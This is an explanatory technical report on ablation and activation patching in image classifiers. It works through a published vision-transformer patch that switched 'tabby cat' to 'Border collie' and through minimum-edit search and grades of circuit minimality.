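# Minimum ablation as a causal test: switching an image classifier's prediction with the smallest possible edit

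## What are ablation and activation patching, and when does a prediction switch?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "tabby cat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every intermediate number it computes, but the numbers are unlabelled, and it is hard to tell which of them matter for the answer. Ablation and activation patching are two methods for finding out. In both, a researcher overwrites some of the intermediate numbers during the computation, leaves the picture as it is, and checks whether the answer changes. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as the study of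 a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms people can understand.

*Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Sonia Joseph, 2024) describes a network whose answer changed from "tabby cat" to "Border collie" when Joseph replaced the output of a single internal part at a single position. She called this edit a "minimum ablation". The switch does not by itself show why the answer changed. The edited part may be where the network separates cats from dogs, or the answer may only have been close to switching already.

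### From a picture to a list of scores

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, uses an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. The classifier turns these into ten scores, called logits, one for each of ten classes, and predicts the class with the highest logit. ImageNet, a photograph collection used in many vision experiments, has 1,000 classes in its usual version, so a classifier for it produces 1,000 logits.

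A logit is not a probability. It can be negative, and the logits for an image do not add up to one; the lecture slides *L27 classifiers* treat them as unnormalised logarithms of probabilities. To get probabilities, the program raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. It follows that the odds between two classes depend only on the gap between their logits:

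P(cat) / P(dog) = e^(logit of cat − logit of dog)

The logit difference is the score of the originally predicted class minus the score of a chosen rival. A single logit means little by itself, because adding 5 to every logit would not change the prediction. If the original class is cat and the rival is dog, cat scores higher while the difference is positive, and the order reverses when it drops below zero. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a third class may by then have overtaken both. A switch means that the top prediction changes from one named class to another, so a researcher who wants to claim one has to check the scores of all the classes.

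Probability distorts the size of an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Their examples come from language models, but the arithmetic is the same for image classifiers. Looking only at the top answer is cruder still, because it misses every edit that moves the scores most of the way to a switch. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the measures across several tasks in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and also recommend the logit difference, in part because probability can miss components that work against the correct answer.

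The difference between the cat and dog logits can shrink because the cat logit fell or because the dog logit rose. An edit that merely damages the network tends to flatten all the logits, which also shrinks the difference. Checking the two logits separately helps distinguish this damage from a real shift towards "dog".

### The parts that a researcher can edit

In this report, a component is any internal part of the classifier that can be edited separately. Its activation is the number or list of numbers (a vector) it produces for a given image.

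A convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, is built from filters, which are small patterns of weights that slide across the image and compute one number at each position. The numbers form a map, high where the pattern is present and low elsewhere, and each layer's filters work on the maps from the layer before. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a convolutional network called VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, with 512 filters in the last, and three further layers that turn the maps into scores. They trained it to recognise types of scene, without labels for objects, but one filter in the last convolutional layer responds to airplanes. An edit can change such a filter's whole map or just one position on it.

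The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced, works differently. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, 768 numbers long in the "Base" version, to which it adds information about the patch's position. In front of the patches it places one extra vector, the CLS token (short for "class"), which starts out the same for every image. The vectors then go through 12 layers, and each layer has two stages:

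- Attention moves information between positions. Each of a layer's 12 attention heads computes, for every position, a set of weights over all the positions, and outputs a correspondingly weighted mixture of their contents.
- A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position by itself.

The final classifier receives only the CLS token from the last layer, so information in the patches must reach that token to affect the prediction. The image in Joseph's attention plots takes up 50 positions, 49 for patches and one for the CLS token. A Base-size transformer has 144 heads, so with 50 positions it has 7,200 head-position pairs, each a possible target.

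One feature of the design makes these edits easier to reason about. Neither stage replaces the vectors that come into it; each adds its output to them. The running total at a position is the residual stream, and at the end the CLS token is a plain sum:

final CLS vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads at CLS + outputs of all MLP layers at CLS

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) writes out this sum for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It splits the attention output into separate heads, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses the same sum. The final classifier in an ordinary vision transformer is a single linear layer, which only multiplies and adds, so each term contributes separately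 to the logit difference. For example, one head may contribute +0.8 to "cat minus dog" and another −0.3.

The shares are exact only for a fixed scale, because a normalisation step rescales the total before the classifier uses it. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) also notes that the simple formula does not carry over directly to some newer transformers, which restrict attention to windows or grids of patches.

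More important, the sum covers direct contributions only. A head in layer 3 adds its output to the total, but it also changes the input to layers 4 to 12. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the MLP layers in a large CLIP model with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. This small drop doesn't show that the MLP layers are unimportant, because the edit left their influence on later attention layers intact.

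### Ablation and patching, step by step

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the present image, usually zero or an average over many images. The network runs as normal up to that component, and the later layers compute their results from the new value, without retraining. Bau and colleagues set to zero the four filters that mattered most for "ski resort", which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had already applied the same test to one unit at a time. Both studies measure accuracy over many images, not whether ablation switches the prediction on a single image.

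The trouble with ablation is that it removes everything the component was carrying. If a head registers "furry", "indoors" and "pointed ears" all at once, setting it to zero deletes all three. Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from another image, and whatever the two images have in common stays roughly as it was. The image that supplies the activation belongs to the source run, and the image that receives it to the recipient run. The procedure goes like this:

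1. Run the network on the source image and store its activations.
2. Run it on the recipient image and note the logits.
3. Run the recipient image again, and at the chosen component overwrite the activation with the stored one.
4. Let all later layers recompute from the altered value.
5. Read the logits and compare them with those from step 2.

A full experiment usually repeats steps 3 to 5 for every component of interest. Software makes this routine. With the Prisma toolkit (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, *Prisma*), a researcher can store and modify activations in more than 75 vision and video models.

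*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) gives a worked example with a vision transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's energy spreads over pitch and time. Inserting the first layer's MLP activation from a vacuum cleaner recording into the model's run on a rain recording raised the "vacuum cleaner" logit from 0.002 to 7.753 and switched the prediction. Patching the second or third MLP instead also switched it. The example covers only one pair of recordings, and replacing an entire MLP layer's activation is a large edit.

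To compare edits across images, researchers often rescale the result:

effect = (patched difference − recipient difference) / (source difference − recipient difference)

A score of zero means the patch did nothing, and a score of one means it brought the logit difference all the way to its value in the source run. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, reports a score of this kind along with the share of examples in which the patch changes the top answer. The two measures can differ, since a patch may move the logit difference 60% of the way on every image without changing the top answer for any of them.

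Researchers use these terms differently. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish ablation from patching, while Cirillo and colleagues count patching as a kind of ablation, and Joseph's "minimum ablation" is a patching edit. This report uses the two terms with the separate meanings given above.

### Why an edit is different from a heatmap

Most explanations of image classifiers that non-specialists see are heatmaps, which mark the supposedly decisive regions of a picture in red. A heatmap can point to a cat's ears, but Gandelsman and colleagues observe that it is less useful for properties without a location, such as an object's size or shape. It also doesn't show the steps between pixels and answer. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka distinguish methods that observe a network as it runs from methods that intervene in it. Some heatmaps go beyond correlation by calculating how the output would respond to a very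 slight change in the pixels, but they don't make that change or test any internal component. *PatchLens* (2026) describes patching as setting an intermediate variable to the value it would have had under a different input, then recording what happens to the output.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that observation and intervention can give very different results. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a blank grid. They then trained probes, small separate classifiers that try to recover the count from a single activation, and compared the results with those from patching activations between images with different counts. By the middle layers, a probe could recover the count from the CLS token with more than 90% accuracy, but patching that token did not change the prediction until the final layers. The activations for image patches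 with shapes in them contained only weak information about the total in the middle layers, yet patching them there could change the answer. Probes recovered the total easily from these activations in the final layers, where patching them had no effect.

So an activation can contain information that the network doesn't use at that point. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images from a toy world of squares and rectangles, which is weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary photographs. But it is enough to show that a probe can find information in an activation without the network's answer depending on it there.

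### A classifier small enough to do by hand

Suppose a classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and three components whose outputs add up. On one photograph of a cat, component A adds +2.0 to the "cat minus dog" logit difference, B adds +0.6, and C adds −1.1, which favors "dog". Removing a component means setting its contribution to zero.

| Edit | Cat minus dog | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 + 0.6 − 1.1 = 1.5 | cat |
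| Remove A | 0.6 − 1.1 = −0.5 | dog |
| Remove B | 2.0 − 1.1 = 0.9 | cat |
| Remove C | 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.6 | cat |

Before any edit, the odds are about 4.5 to 1 in favour of cat. Removing A switches the class, but removing B only lowers the odds to about 2.5 to 1, which would not show in a record of top answers alone. Removal sets a value to zero, while patching replaces it with the value from another image. If A contributes x on that source image, the new difference is x − 0.5, so the class switches whenever x is below 0.5.

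A component is necessary for a prediction if disabling it makes the prediction disappear, and sufficient if restoring or inserting that component alone makes the prediction appear. A is necessary in this sense for "cat" on this photograph, at least when the replacement is zero, and B is not.

If C adds −2.1 instead of −1.1 and A and B stay the same, the difference starts at 0.5 and the prediction is still "cat". Removing B's contribution of 0.6 now lowers the difference to −0.1, which switches the class.

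## How did editing one attention head change "tabby cat" to "Border collie"?

In the toy classifier, removing one component was enough to turn "cat" into "dog". Sonia Joseph reports finding an edit of this kind in a trained vision transformer with 1,000 classes. She describes it briefly in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a post introducing the Prisma toolkit. Joseph wrote the post in collaboration with Neel Nanda, and they published it on 13 March 2024.

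Replacing the output of attention head 4 in layer 11 at a single position, the CLS token, changed the top prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". According to Joseph and Nanda, the head's output at that position gathers information from the image patches that show the cat's ears and face.

The code is in a tutorial notebook called "Main ViT Demo". In the text of the post, Joseph and Nanda do not name the model, identify the images or state which image supplied the new activation. They also don't give the logits before or after the edit, so a reader cannot tell whether the model's prediction was already close to switching.

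### What Joseph replaced

Joseph adapted Prisma from TransformerLens, a library for similar experiments on language models. Prisma works through hooks, which are small pieces of code that run whenever the program computes a chosen activation. A hook can either store that activation or replace it with another, and activation patching needs one hook of each kind.

The activation in this case goes by the letter z. To produce it, an attention head first computes a "value" vector for every position from the contents of that position. In a Base-size transformer, this vector has 64 numbers. The head then mixes the value vectors using its attention weights. With 50 positions, the result for the CLS token is:

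z at CLS = weight 1 × value 1 + weight 2 × value 2 + … + weight 50 × value 50

The weights are positive and add up to one, so z is a weighted average. Each position's average is one row of a table, and Joseph overwrote the CLS row.

The claim about ears and a face comes from the weights. If the CLS token gives a high weight to a patch with an ear in it, then z includes a lot of that patch's value vector, but the weight does not show what that vector contains. Attention layers before layer 11 have repeatedly moved information between positions, so the vector at an ear patch may also carry information about the rest of the picture. Joseph and Nanda do not report the more direct test of replacing only the ear and face terms in the sum above.

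### How large the edit was

The size of the edit depends on which model was used, and the evidence for that is indirect. Joseph and Nanda's attention plots have 50 positions, which fits a Base-size vision transformer that cuts a 224-pixel-wide image into 32-pixel-wide patches (7 × 7 + 1 = 50). The count also fits a three-layer toy transformer that Joseph and Nanda released with the same patch size, and the plots may come from that model. But the toy transformer has no layer 11, so it cannot be the network in the demonstration.

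Joseph's *Vision Transformer (ViT) Prisma Library*, an early guide to the software, includes example code that loads the Base model with 32-pixel patches. That model is therefore a good candidate, but not a certain one, because the same example also loads a Base model with 16-pixel patches. With 16-pixel patches, the image would have 14 × 14 + 1 = 197 positions.

If Joseph used the 32-pixel model, the edit replaced one of its 7,200 head-and-position vectors, or 64 of 460,800 numbers (about 0.014%). In the 16-pixel model, it would have replaced one of 28,368 vectors. These totals follow from the standard design, and Joseph and Nanda do not report them.

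Joseph's edit changed one vector in 7,200. That fraction understates the size of the edit, because the edit was close to the end of the computation, while most of the vectors are several steps away from the classifier.

### From the head to the class scores

TransformerLens numbers layers from zero. If Prisma's numbering is the same, layer 11 is the twelfth and last layer of a Base-size model, and the new vector has only a short way to go:

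1. The head's output matrix, a fixed table of weights, turns the 64 numbers into 768.
2. The network adds these to the residual stream at the CLS token, along with the outputs of the other eleven heads in the layer. Those outputs are the same as before, because all twelve heads work in parallel from the same input.
3. The last MLP takes in the altered CLS vector and adds its own output, which usually changes as a result.
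4. The final normalisation step rescales the total.
5. The classifier multiplies the rescaled vector by its weights and produces the 1,000 logits.

The first two steps come down to one line:

altered CLS vector = original CLS vector + (new z − old z) × output matrix

Both CLS vectors are taken just before the last MLP, so the edit affects the prediction only through the difference between the new and old values of z. If the head had produced the same z on both images, the patch would have had no effect, however important the head was.

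In a 12-layer Base model, the final CLS vector is the sum of 157 terms, ignoring small constants. These are the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Joseph's edit changes one head output directly, which in turn changes the output of the last MLP. The other 155 terms stay the same.

The last MLP's response can greatly change the effect of an ablation. In the toy classifier, removing A (+2.0) left a difference of −0.5 because B (+0.6) and C (−1.1) stayed the same. Now suppose B is an MLP that comes after A and always contributes 0.3 times as much. It still adds 0.6 on the original photograph, so the total is 1.5 as before. But setting A to zero also sets B to zero, and the difference falls to −1.1. An MLP could also compensate for the removal. If B rose to 1.3 when A was missing, the difference would be 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.2, and the prediction would still be "cat".

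This is why a researcher cannot always predict a switch from the head's direct contribution to the logits. Prisma can calculate direct contributions for whole layers and individual heads, using direct logit attribution. Patching the head and letting the MLP recompute gives the combined effect of the head's direct contribution and the resulting change in the MLP's output. To separate the two, the researcher would have to rerun the edit with the MLP's output fixed at its original value.

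### Only twelve vectors in the last layer can affect the answer

If Joseph had edited the same head at a patch in the corner of the picture, the new vector would have entered the residual stream at that patch. The last MLP and the normalisation step would have processed it there, since both handle each position separately. But the classifier uses only the CLS token, and no stage after layer 11's attention moves information between positions. The change would therefore never have reached the CLS token, and all 1,000 logits would have been the same as without the edit.

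Of the 600 head-and-position vectors in the last layer (12 heads at 50 positions), 588 cannot affect the prediction on any image. The other 12 are the heads' outputs at the CLS token. Edits to patches in earlier layers can still reach the CLS token. For example, attention heads in layer 11 may copy information from a patch edited in layer 10.

Joseph narrowed the edit to one head and one position, but the position follows from the model's architecture, since only the CLS token's output from the last layer affects the prediction. Replacing head 4's output at all 50 positions would have given the same logits as replacing it at the CLS position alone. The experiment showed that replacing head 4's output was enough to switch the prediction, which a researcher looking only in the last layer could discover by testing the twelve heads one at a time.

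Those twelve runs would also show whether head 4 is special. If patching any of several heads switched the prediction, "Border collie" was probably already close behind "tabby cat". If only head 4 did, and the next most effective head barely moved the logit difference, the case that head 4 has a particular role would be much stronger. Joseph and Nanda give no figures for the other eleven heads in the post.

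### A picture with both animals in it

The image seems to have contained both a cat and a dog, though Joseph and Nanda do not say so directly. In their list of open problems, they mention a patch "to the right of the Border Collie" and ask whether the head has the same effect on other images with both cats and dogs. They call the head the "Cat-Dog Decider Head" and suggest that it normally moves the prediction from "Border collie" to "tabby cat".

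If that is right, the network had already found evidence for a dog in the picture, so the edit did not have to supply any. Head 4's output had made the evidence for the cat stronger than the evidence for the dog, and replacing that output, as Joseph did, reversed this.

Suppose the toy classifier's photograph also has a dog in it, and that C's contribution of −1.1 comes from the dog. Removing A switches the prediction to "dog", as before. If we crop the dog out, C contributes nothing, so the difference starts at 2.6. Removing A then lowers it to 0.6, and the prediction is still "cat". A contributes the same amount in both photographs, but removing it switches the class only when the dog is in the picture.

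We can't tell how much of the change this explains without knowing the source image. An activation from a picture of a collie might have added evidence for "Border collie" as well as removing evidence for "tabby cat". Looking at how each logit changed would help separate the two effects. If the tabby logit dropped sharply and the collie logit hardly moved, the edit mostly removed evidence for the cat.

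Other results in the post suggest that the network separates cats from dogs late. Joseph and Nanda used the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and feeds an intermediate vector straight into the final classifier. On a photograph of a cat, the vectors just before block 9 gave "dog", and "cat" first appeared just before block 10. Using direct logit attribution, they also found that the tabby and collie classes began to separate from "banana", a much easier distinction, at the eighth layer.

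These observations fit with a head in layer 11 affecting the choice between cat and dog. They also suggest that other parts of the model are involved, since "cat" had already appeared in the logit lens before layer 11 ran. When a reader remarked on how poorly the logit lens worked in earlier layers, Joseph answered that different layers may encode information along different directions, so the results might be misleading. She proposed checking them with the Tuned Lens, which trains a separate probe for each block.

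### How much the nickname assumes

"Cat-Dog Decider Head" is a broader name than the experiment supports. ImageNet has separate classes for more than a hundred dog breeds and several kinds of cat, and the demonstration concerns one class from each group. If head 4 carries general information about cats, patching it should also lower the logits for Persian and Siamese cats. If the effect is confined to the tabby class, "tabby detector" might be a better name. Comparing all 1,000 logits before and after the edit would help distinguish these possibilities, even on the original image.

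Joseph and Nanda consider the head's role unsettled. They ask how general it is, and whether it has the same effect on other pictures of cats with dogs. They also ask what the full circuit for cats and dogs would be "according to the rigorous definition of a circuit", and list finishing it as a task for other researchers. A full circuit must include the earlier components that put information about the cat into the ear and face patches, since head 4 can only collect what is already there. It must also include the components that register the dog.

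They also ask about the patch to the right of the collie, which they call a "notebook/scratchpad token". The name suggests that the network uses this patch to hold information about other parts of the picture. They propose training linear probes on it to measure how much information about cats and dogs it contains at each layer. As Huang and Chang's counting experiment showed, a successful probe would not mean that the network uses the information at that point, so activation patching at the same position would be a sensible second step. The patching would have to happen before the attention stage of layer 11, because after that nothing at this position can reach the classifier.

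### In what sense the edit was a minimum

Joseph and Nanda do not define "minimum ablation", their other name for the patch, or report a search for smaller edits. The patch changed one head's vector at one position, so no search is needed to show that it is minimal if one counts whole vectors. But it changed up to 64 individual numbers, and perhaps ten of them would have been enough. By either count, a different head or an MLP might have switched the prediction equally well.

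They describe patching as a "powerful tool for understanding and manipulating" the model's decisions, and compare the result with Gandelsman and colleagues' removal of heads that respond to misleading cues in CLIP. The switch is good evidence that patching can manipulate decisions, since replacing one vector changed the class on at least one image. The claim about understanding is harder to support. The observation about ears and a face plausibly explains what the head contributes, but it comes from attention weights, and the patch replaced the whole vector at once.

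### What came after the demonstration

At the time of the post, Prisma supported standard vision transformers from a public model collection called timm, along with TinyCLIP (a small version of CLIP), a video transformer and the group's own small models. The 2025 paper on Prisma by Joseph, Suresh and colleagues adds more than 80 pretrained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that try to break an activation down into separate, more interpretable features. It also adds transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation using such features. Researchers could use these tools to investigate which features in the input to head 4 relate to cats. That would be a finer test than replacing the whole vector, but the tools alone do not answer the questions about the head.

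Joseph and Nanda released nine tiny vision transformers and suggested looking for recurring circuits in those with one to four layers, which have far fewer components to check. These models are not very good at recognising photographs. Joseph lists ImageNet accuracy of 33% for the four-layer version with MLPs and 17% for the attention-only version. A cat-dog circuit would be easier to trace in such a network, but a 12-layer model might not separate the two animals in the same way.

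No title on Joseph's publication list, which includes eight papers from 2025, mentions the cat-dog circuit. Other groups do not appear to have published a follow-up either, although a replication in someone's notebook would be easy to miss. The case for head 4 therefore still depends on the original demonstration.

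## What counts as the smallest edit, and how is it found?

Joseph and Nanda left "minimum ablation" undefined, but computer vision already had a definition that nearly fits. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) wanted to explain why a classifier labels a bird a Crested Auklet rather than, say, a Red-faced Cormorant. They inserted pieces of the network's internal representation of a cormorant photograph into its representation of the auklet photograph, and looked for the fewest pieces that would change the prediction to "cormorant". They called this the minimum-edit counterfactual problem.

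### The problem as a formula

Goyal and colleagues split a convolutional network into two parts. The first, f, turns an image into a grid of cells, each holding a list of filter outputs, and the second, g, turns the grid into class scores. In their bird classifier, a VGG-16 network, the grid has 7 × 7 cells with 512 numbers each. One edit replaces all 512 numbers in one cell with those from a cell in the other image's grid, so a component here is the layer's entire output at one image position.

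The problem is then to

minimise a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

subject to: g((1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)) gives its highest score to class c′

The symbols mean the following:

- I is the recipient image, which the network assigns to class c. I′ is the source image, which it assigns to class c′. Goyal and colleagues call them the query and the distractor.
- f(I) and f(I′) are the two grids, written as tables with one row per cell. For the birds, n is 49.
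- a is a list of n entries, each 0 or 1. A 1 means "overwrite this cell", so the sum of the entries is the number of edits.
- P is a permutation matrix, which puts the rows of f(I′) in a different order. It allows a beak in the corner of one photograph to replace a beak in the centre of the other.
- ∘ multiplies each row of a table by the matching entry of the list. The first term therefore keeps the unedited rows and sets the rest to zero, and the second term fills the gaps from the source image.

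A solution always exists, because overwriting all the cells and keeping their order reproduces the source image's grid, which the network already classifies as c′.

Activation patching usually puts an activation back into the same component it came from, so P can be dropped from the formula. Joseph's edit then fits if the rows are the twelve heads of layer 11 at the CLS token and *a* has a single 1, at head 4. For heads in several layers, the formula needs some adjustment because editing an early head also changes the inputs of later heads, but the aim is still to have as few 1s as possible.

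### Searching one edit at a time

With 49 cells in each image there are 2,401 possible single edits, about 2.8 million pairs of edits and about 2 billion triples. Goyal and colleagues did not try to go through them all. They used a greedy search, which makes the best single edit available and then looks for the next one:

1. Try every pairing of a recipient cell with a source cell, running g each time.
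2. Keep the edit that gives c′ the highest log-probability.
3. Repeat, leaving out the edits already made, until c′ scores higher than c.

The number of runs grows with the number of edits times the square of the number of cells, though each run repeats only g. The probability of c′ can rise because a third class's probability fell, so the chosen edit is not always the one that most reduces the logit difference between c and c′. The stopping rule compares only those two classes, so one of the other 198 species may score higher than both, in which case the prediction has not switched to c′.

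Goyal and colleagues also tried a faster way to choose each edit. They let the entries of a be fractions that add up to one, and let each row of P be a weighted mixture of source cells. Gradient descent can then adjust all these numbers together, while extra penalty terms push them back towards 0 and 1. On the birds, this continuous relaxation chose the same edit as the exhaustive search in 79.98% of cases, and on average it reached 92% of the probability for c′ that the exhaustive search achieved. Both figures compare ways of choosing the next edit, so they don't show how often a series of such choices reaches the true minimum.

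The exhaustive version of the greedy search needed the following numbers of edits:

| Images | Cells in grid | Classifier accuracy | Average edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 98.4% | 2.67 |
| Sanskrit characters (Omniglot) | 16 | 66.8% | 1.46 |
| Birds, rival species chosen at random | 49 | 79.4% | 7.4 |
| Birds, rival species with similar attributes | 49 | 79.4% | 5.3 |

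These are upper bounds on the average minimum, because greedy search can return more edits than necessary. The low figure for Sanskrit characters may partly reflect a weak classifier, whose top two scores are probably close on many images. Making 7.4 edits overwrites about 3,800 of the 25,088 numbers in the grid, so it is not a small intervention.

The search mostly chose sensible places to edit. On artificial images with one shape in a 3 × 3 grid, it found the right cells every time. On the bird photographs, 97% of the chosen cells lay on the bird. They were near a labelled body part 75% of the time in the recipient image and 80% in the source image, but the two cells showed the same part only 20% of the time. In one case, the search replaced a bird's head with the other bird's long legs. This raised the network's score for the rival species, but the edit is hard to interpret as an explanation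 of how the two species differ.

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the edits could teach people to tell birds apart. Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning averaged 78.77% accuracy with feedback that highlighted the edited regions, 74.29% with heatmaps and 71.09% when told only that an answer was wrong. This evidence is weak, because the confidence level was 87% for the comparison with no explanation and only 51% for the comparison with heatmaps. Among nine people with no knowledge of machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with the highlighted edits and 61.7% without them.

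### Fewest of what?

The smallest edit depends on the rival class. When Goyal and colleagues replaced the source image with another of the same species, the search picked the same recipient cell as most important 78% of the time, compared with 42% when the new image showed a different species. The minimum edit from "tabby cat" to "Border collie" may therefore involve different components from the one to "Persian cat".

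The smallest edit also depends on which replacements the search can use. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) let the search draw on several source images of the rival class, and switched the prediction with fewer edits. To avoid swapping heads for legs, they used a separate network to score how similar two cells are in content, and ran the classifier only on the most similar 10% of pairs. This made the search about ten times faster than the original. In *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) kept the same formula but excluded cells outside the animal, and tried the cells with the most influence on the prediction first. Adding candidates to the list can lower the true minimum but never raise it, so two studies can correctly report different minimums for the same network and photograph.

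The size of the minimum edit also depends on the unit we count. Suppose a prediction switches only when three heads in one layer change together. The minimum edit is three if we count heads, one if we count layers, and perhaps forty if we count individual numbers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that results for circuits likewise depend on how researchers divide the network into parts, which variables they intervene on and how they measure faithfulness.

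Counting components also ignores how far each value moves. In the toy classifier, A adds 2.0 to the "cat minus dog" difference, B adds 0.6 and C adds −1.1, for a total of 1.5. If we may choose any new values, we can switch the class by lowering A alone by slightly more than 1.5, or by lowering all three by slightly more than 0.5 each. The straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the old and new values is about 1.5 for the edit to A and √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.87, for the edit to all three. The second edit is therefore smaller by distance, even though it changes more components.

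In ablation and patching, researchers usually fix the replacement values in advance, so they choose only which components to edit. The minimum edit is then the one with the fewest components, even if editing more components would change the activations less.

### Where greedy search goes wrong

If every component contributes a fixed amount to the logit difference, greedy search between two classes always finds the minimum, because making the largest reductions first takes the difference below zero in the fewest steps. It can fail when components interact. Here is a classifier with three components, D, E and F, in which the effect of editing E depends on whether F is still in place:

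| Components edited | Cat minus dog | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | cat |
| D | 0.9 | cat |
| E alone, or F alone | 1.4 | cat |
| D with E, or D with F | 0.8 | cat |
| E and F | −0.5 | dog |
| D, E and F | −1.1 | dog |

E and F behave like backups for each other. Removing either one causes a drop of only 0.1, but removing both causes a drop of 2.0. This could happen if two heads carried the same information about the cat and a later layer could use either copy.

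Greedy search edits D first because that lowers the difference to 0.9, the lowest any single edit can reach. It then adds E or F, which lowers the difference to 0.8, and finally the remaining one, which lowers it to −1.1. The search makes three edits, although E and F alone would have been enough. Rechecking each edit at the end corrects the mistake in this case. Restoring D to its original value leaves the difference at −0.5, so D's edit is unnecessary. Restoring E or F brings "cat" back, so both of those edits are needed.

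This kind of pruning does not always help. Suppose the example had two more components, G and H, and editing either one lowered the difference by 0.5, regardless of other edits. Greedy search would then take D (leaving a difference of 0.9), G (0.4) and H (−0.1). Pruning could not remove any of the three, because restoring any one would bring the difference back above zero. The edit would therefore remain one component larger than the pair E and F.

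### Four grades of minimality

The edit of D, G and H is minimal in one sense but not in another. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality. It defines them for circuits, which must reproduce the network's behaviour with everything else disabled, but the definitions apply equally well to edits that must switch the predicted class.

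Their example is a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. Six components feed into an XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Component v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ each output x₁, v₄ and v₅ each output x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ always outputs 0. Each pair of identical components cancels out in the XOR, so the whole network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs x₂ for every combination of inputs.

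- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal breaks it. All six components together qualify: removing v₁ breaks the circuit, but removing v₆ makes no difference.
- A locally minimal circuit breaks when any single component goes. The set v₁, v₂, v₃ is an example. It is still wasteful, because v₂ and v₃ cancel, and removing both of them leaves v₁, which works by itself.
- A subset-minimal circuit has no smaller part that works. The pair v₂ and v₄ outputs x₁ XOR x₁ XOR x₂, which equals x₂, and neither component can do this alone.
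- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of any that work. Here it is v₁.

Hadad and colleagues give the first five components as their example of quasi-minimality. That set is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five makes it fail, so the full set of six better shows the difference between the two properties.

In the toy classifier, editing D, E and F is only quasi-minimal, because the prediction still switches without editing D. Editing D, G and H is subset-minimal. Editing E and F is cardinally minimal, which is what "minimum edit" means here.

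Stricter grades of minimality take more tests to reach. For circuits, Hadad and colleagues compare methods that start with the whole network and remove components as long as the behaviour is preserved. A binary search, which removes components in large blocks, finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of tests that grows with the logarithm of the number of components, or about 8 tests for the 144 heads of a Base-size transformer. Going through the heads one at a time takes 144 tests. Repeating such passes until no more heads can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit and may take up to 10,440 tests.

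None of these methods guarantees even a subset-minimal result in general. Hadad and colleagues show why with a network that computes v₁ − v₂ + v₃, where v₁ and v₂ are always equal. Removing any one component changes the output, so a search that removes one at a time stops immediately and keeps all three, even though v₃ alone would give the same output because v₁ and v₂ cancel.

A single pass does guarantee subset-minimality if the test is monotonic, meaning that a set that passes still passes when we add components to it. Testing for a class switch is not always monotonic. In the original toy classifier, removing A gives −0.5 and switches the class to "dog". Removing both A and C gives 0.6, which is "cat" again, because C was the evidence for "dog". Hadad and colleagues prove that certain tests are monotonic by construction, but those tests require a circuit to stay faithful over whole ranges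 of inputs and activations.

### Keeping "cat" and losing "cat"

Replacing the small sets discussed so far changes the prediction. Researchers also look for the smallest set that preserves the prediction when they replace everything else. The two sets can differ greatly in size.

In the classifier with D, E and F, editing D and F leaves a difference of 0.8, so E preserves "cat" by itself, and F can do the same. The smallest preserving set therefore has one component, and the smallest switching edit has two. The switching edit is the smaller of the two in a network where ten components each contribute 0.3 and everything else contributes a fixed −2.8. The difference there is 0.2, so removing any one of the ten switches the class, and preserving "cat" takes all ten.

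Hadad and colleagues connect the two problems. They call a set of components a blocking set if disabling it leaves no working circuit. Every working circuit must therefore share at least one component with every blocking set, or it would survive when that set was disabled. They prove that, for monotonic tests, the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit, and the smallest set that shares a component with every working circuit is the smallest blocking set.

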